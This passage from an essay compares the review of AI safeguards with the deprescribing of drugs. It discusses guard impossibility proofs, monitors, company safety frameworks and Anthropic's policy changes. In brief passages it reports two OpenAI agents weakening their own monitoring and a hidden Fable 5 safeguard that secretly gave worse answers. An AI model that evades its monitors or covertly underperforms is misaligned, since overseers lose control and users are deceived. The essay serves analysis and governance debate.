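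The reviewer should also write a few sentences giving the reason for the judgement and the evidence that would change it. "The trick failed in all 200 attempts on the current model, and we would reconsider if it worked on the next one" gives a later reviewer something to check, while "Threat no longer credible" is little better than a tick. To find out whether reviews have become a formality, a company could occasionally plant an entry with an obvious flaw, such as a test result for a model it retired a year ago, and see whether anyone objects.

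### A proof that no guardrail is perfect in general

Nobody can promise, in general, that better engineering will replace judgement with filters that never make mistakes, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in November in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They define a guard as any program that reads what a model has written and either blocks it or lets it through. A perfect guard would block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. They show that if a model could write any text of any length, a perfect guard exists only when some procedure can always work out, in a finite time, whether a text breaks the policy.

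A program can enforce a ban on certain phrases by searching the text for them, but no guard can perfectly enforce a ban on computer programs that would ever delete a user's files. Suppose someone had a guard that enforced the second ban perfectly, and she wanted to know whether an unrelated program, P, would ever finish running. She could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and deletes the files as soon as P finishes. The new program is harmful only if P finishes, so she could learn whether P finishes by checking whether the guard blocks the new program. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer that question for every program, so the perfect guard can't exist.

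Under a policy of this kind, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

This matters less for real filters than it seems to. A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can still err rarely in practice, because the mistakes may be on texts that hardly anybody would ever write, and the proof sets no minimum error rate. Real models also have a maximum output length. For outputs of limited length, a perfect guard exists in principle, though the proof doesn't show how to find it or what resources it would need. The proof covers harmful instructions only for an imaginary reader who carries out any instructions exactly and never runs out of time, and it doesn't cover persuasion. It also gives no reason to think that a person reading the same texts would make fewer mistakes than a program.

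Amer and colleagues also identify a case in which perfect enforcement is possible. Nobody can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete files, but a monitor that watches the program run can stop it when it tries. The monitor must be able to see and block every action. This is hard to achieve, as OpenAI found when two of its agents weakened their own monitoring.

For policies that depend on meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating how many errors are acceptable, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. The attacker matters because an average can hide a serious problem:

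Expected damage per use ≥ share of uses by attackers × their chance of success × least damage from a success

Suppose that out of a million uses a week, one in 10,000 is an attack, and one in 100 attacks succeeds. The guard lets an attack through in only one use in a million, which looks excellent, but that is still about one successful attack a week. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the attackers get, which the formula doesn't measure.

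The proof implies that a filter's mistakes are not in themselves a reason to remove it, since for many policies any replacement would also make some. Nor can its owner justify keeping a bad filter by promising a perfect one later. Amer and colleagues add that blocking more is not necessarily safer, because a guard might withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. They did not observe this and raise it only as a possibility, but it fits the case of a nurse who can't get an answer about an overdose.

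### OpenAI's change from style rules to values

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement for situations that their instructions don't cover. The models must still keep within firm boundaries and accept human oversight.

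Rules about style are sensible ones to remove first, because a user can ask for a shorter answer if the model misjudges the length. A mistake about a nerve agent can't be fixed that way, which is a good reason to keep a fixed rule on that subject even if it sometimes blocks a chemist.

A style rule can have an unrecorded second use, as GPT-4o's main reward signal did. For example, a rule against opening answers with a compliment looks like a matter of taste, but it may also limit flattery. A reviewer who classed it as a style rule could remove a protection without noticing.

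Values are also harder to test than rules. A few lines of code can count the answers that open with a compliment, but people have to read an answer to decide whether it shows care, and they will sometimes disagree. The change also relies more on the model's interpretation of what people want, which the two agents that weakened their monitoring got wrong. Putting faithfulness to human intent first is a reasonable response to that kind of error, but the revision is only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether training on it improves models' judgement.

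In the meantime, OpenAI could check the new models' answers against the retired rules, without enforcing them, and read a sample of the answers that broke a rule. If the model usually had a good reason for breaking it, the company was right to retire the rule, but if the answers were simply worse, the rule was still useful.

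## Who should decide, and where the comparison with medicine fails

Removing a safeguard takes judgement, so it matters who makes the decision. In medicine, several people share the decision. The pharmacist reviews the patient's medications and recommends changes, the patient can refuse any of them, and whoever signs the next prescription is responsible for it. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may also have a view but is often the hardest to reach.

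### Why doctors hesitate to stop a colleague's drug

A GP may not know why a specialist started a drug, according to the British government's overprescribing review. Fear of blame probably also discourages GPs from stopping it. Suppose the GP stops the 84-year-old woman's nitrate, which a hospital started, and she has a heart attack a month later. Nitrates relieve angina and do little to prevent heart attacks, but her family will still want to know who stopped her heart drug. If the GP renews it instead, and it lowers her blood pressure until she faints and breaks a hip, hardly anyone will ask who renewed it. Renewing the drug also takes seconds, while finding out from the hospital why it was started may take weeks.

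The GP could write to the hospital to say she plans to stop the nitrate in a month unless someone there objects. This would give the specialist a chance to supply a missing reason, and the drug would not continue just because nobody replied.

### Who plays each part for a safeguard

When an AI safeguard is reviewed, the reviewer is like the pharmacist, and the team that added the safeguard is like the original prescriber. Sometimes the prescriber is partly outside the company. For example, Anthropic trained Fable 5's extra cybersecurity classifier while the US government was keeping the model out of use. An engineer who wants to relax that classifier is therefore in much the same position as the GP with the nitrate.

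The patient's role is the hardest to carry over to AI safeguards. A woman who takes a statin gets both the aching muscles and the protection, so she can weigh one against the other. A filter on malicious code inconveniences a programmer but protects a hospital whose records a criminal would otherwise have stolen. A break-even calculation can include both effects, but someone still has to represent the hospital's interests when the company chooses the numbers.

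In a few cases, medical treatment affects people besides the patient. NHS England tells reviewers to consider antimicrobial resistance, because an antibiotic can help one patient while making infections harder to treat in others. Removing a filter is a bit like prescribing that antibiotic because it can also put others at risk, so the user's wishes alone shouldn't decide it. Those wishes should count for more when the safeguard protects the user, as a limit on flattery does.

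The financial incentives also differ. When a patient stops a drug, its manufacturer loses a sale but doesn't make the decision. An AI developer decides for itself whether to remove a filter, and it usually gains by doing so because customers dislike interruptions.

A company can also have an incentive to keep safeguards it doesn't need. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes Anthropic as valued at $965 billion, heavily reliant on federal contracts and planning a stock-market listing, just after the government had shown that it could take the company's best models offline. A company in that position might keep a useless classifier to avoid another dispute with the government.

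### Four possible deciders

| Who decides | What they know best | Which way they may lean |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | What the safeguard costs users | Towards removal, since complaints reach them first |
| Separate safety team | Why the safeguard exists and how people misuse the model | Towards keeping it, since they would be blamed for a disaster |
| Outside experts | The danger itself, such as virology or hacking | Towards whoever pays them, unless there are rules against it |
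| Government testers | Threats that are secret | Towards caution, or towards what the government of the day wants |

Many companies have not committed in writing to an independent check of the second kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. The scores cover only the documents, so a company could have a capable safety team that its framework doesn't mention.

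Anthropic's officer doesn't decide alone either. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer and the chief executive jointly make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release a model. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's sales. The board and the trust that helps govern the company learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

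The rules for outside reviewers are stricter. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there, and the trust must approve the choice. But a review is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must recommend further ways to reduce risk, but nobody has to ask them which safeguards are no longer needed.

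One advantage of government testers is that the company doesn't choose them. According to Anthropic, testers from the US Commerce Department tried Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the June suspension and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why a single bypass justified taking the model offline. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that the real cause may have been a feud over military use of Claude. Bove reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so the feud was real, but its role in the suspension is only a suspicion.

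Secrecy is a more certain problem, because a developer can't plan to loosen a safeguard without knowing what it would have to prove. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the government reportedly finalised its framework for testing advanced models in August but didn't publish it.

Anthropic has proposed a shared scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and a company could use it to score a proposed removal. The scale would measure how much ability the bypass gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Removing a filter is in effect a bypass that works on the first try and that everyone can find, so it gets the most serious score on the last two measures, and the decision depends on the first two.

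Those marks could also determine who has to agree to a change. A product team can reasonably retire a rule about answer length on its own. For a fraud filter, the product team could propose the change and the safety team approve it, with a deadline so that a slow reply doesn't block the change. For a safeguard against biological weapons, someone with no financial stake should have to agree first.

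### What companies' frameworks require

Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Several measure their risks against their competitors', so these companies could weaken their protections together without breaking their own rules. Some commitments had already weakened without a clear justification.

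Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not due only to judging a young industry by the standards of nuclear power.

The law gives these documents some force. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could unintentionally encourage companies to promise less, in vaguer terms that are harder to violate.

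Stelling and colleagues scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Under version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, once the company has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it can either keep the safeguard as described or change it and report any noteworthy change, generally in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that a lasting change doesn't significantly increase the risk. The reports are three to six months apart, so the public may learn of a weakening months after it happened, like a GP who hears in August that a hospital stopped a patient's drug in March.

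### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's most disputed loosening of a safeguard changed a promise in its original policy. As GovAI explains, the company had committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. In version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to do the latter alone.

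Anthropic gave several reasons. Its danger levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Governments had moved slowly, and the strictest protections might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

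The main argument, given in the policy, is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

The case against the change is partly about trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. Another objection is that every developer can use the argument from competition. The promise was useful mainly because it would bind the company when competition was fiercest, so dropping it because of competition defeats its main purpose.

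Anthropic handled parts of this as a good reviewer would. It published its reasons and kept the old versions available. It also kept a narrower promise that, if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. But the main replacements for the old promise are regular reports and a list of public goals that the company calls nonbinding. These help outsiders see a problem but don't oblige anyone to stop.

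Nine months later, on November 30, Anthropic said it had nonetheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is decent evidence that the company will hold back without a rule, at least for a time, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it were falling behind. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and since February any such restraint by Anthropic has been mostly voluntary.

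### A restriction that users could not see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, most of its new safeguards visibly sent the user to a weaker model. One safeguard instead made Fable 5 answer less well than it could when someone asked for help building an advanced AI model, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's description, which says the safeguard could alter the request, adjust the model's internal activity or use a lightly retrained version. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

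Critics found the restriction within hours, in a paragraph of a 319-page document. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. It now sends flagged requests to an Opus model and tells the user.

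Anthropic had a plausible reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and have very few false positives, the company explained in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It warned that users might see more false positives once the safeguard was visible. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether.

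Anthropic's motives for the restriction were mixed. In its *System Card* (2026), the company says it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards, but elsewhere in the document it calls the original version "competitive use safeguards". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the document, accepts both motives as legitimate but calls the secrecy a serious mistake. Anthropic gains commercially from keeping this restriction, whereas it would gain from removing most others, so an outside reviewer is needed in both cases.

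Hidden safeguards are also much harder to review. Suppose Fable 5 handled a billion requests a week, an invented figure. The 0.03% that were flagged would come to 300,000, and if one in 20 of those were flagged by mistake, 15,000 harmless requests a week would get a deliberately poor answer. The people who sent them couldn't complain about the safeguard, because they would think the model was bad at the task. Similarly, if a pharmacist secretly filled a bottle with weaker tablets, the patient would report that the drug had stopped working, and the doctor might raise the dose.

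Side effects are easy to miss for the same reason. Early prototypes of the restriction made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and led to apparent distress, but a user would have seen only a bad answer. In response, Anthropic tracked signs of distress as it developed the later versions.

The workings of some safeguards, such as monitoring for suspicious accounts, have to stay secret. The company can still tell users that the monitoring exists, and show an outside reviewer how it works and a sample of the cases it flagged. Complaints will never prompt a review of a hidden safeguard, so it also needs an earlier review date than a visible one.

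### Where a safeguard differs from a medicine

High blood pressure doesn't get worse because a doctor announces a plan to stop treating it, but attackers can read that a safeguard is being removed and come back the same day. Bacteria also adapt, by evolving resistance to drugs, but attackers can publish instructions for other attackers. Anthropic says it can't guarantee its protections against "continually adaptive attackers", and the results of a test without a filter can also go out of date quickly. This is a reason to be more cautious about removing safeguards than about stopping medicines. It is also a reason to review safeguards more often, because attackers can make a filter useless long before its review date, though the right response will often be to replace the filter.

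The scale of a mistake also calls for more caution. If stopping a drug has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, a pharmacist who stops it for one patient will almost certainly not cause one. A company that makes a change with the same risk per user for 100 million users should expect about 100 disasters. Thousands of pharmacists make different decisions, so some patients stay on the drug and researchers can compare them with those who stopped. When one company changes everything at once, researchers have no comparison group unless the company deliberately leaves some users out. Releasing the change in stages reduces the danger, but less so for safeguards that block dangerous information, because one user in the first group can pass it to everyone else.

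Unlike most drugs, most safeguards have no trial evidence behind them. Even when a safeguard is tested, the evidence may go out of date. A statin doesn't change during a six-year trial, but Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time its laboratory studies finished. This lack of lasting evidence is a reason to be more cautious about removing safeguards against catastrophic risks, because nobody can look up how much harm removal would cause. It is a reason to be less cautious when the risks are mild, because testing is quick and safe. A company that doesn't know whether a rule against slang does any good can switch it off for some users and find out within days, at little risk to anyone.

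Removing a filter may need less caution than stopping a drug, because a model doesn't get withdrawal symptoms. There is no biological reason to spend months on the last small step of a taper, as there may be with an antidepressant. But people and other software can come to rely on a filter. When Fable 5 blocks a request from another company's program, it returns a code for the reason. A business might use those codes to alert its staff that a customer needs help, and the alerts would stop without warning if Anthropic removed the filter. A few weeks' notice would deal with most problems of this kind and take far less time than a taper.

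Finally, a company that has practised can often restore a filter in minutes, while a patient who restarts an antidepressant may take days or weeks to recover. When the possible harm is minor or easy to put right, companies could therefore be less cautious than doctors and experiment more than they do now. But restoring a filter does not undo permanent harm, such as a leaked medical record. And if a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, people can keep a copy without the safeguard whatever the developer does later, so that developer needs to be more careful than a pharmacist stopping almost any drug.
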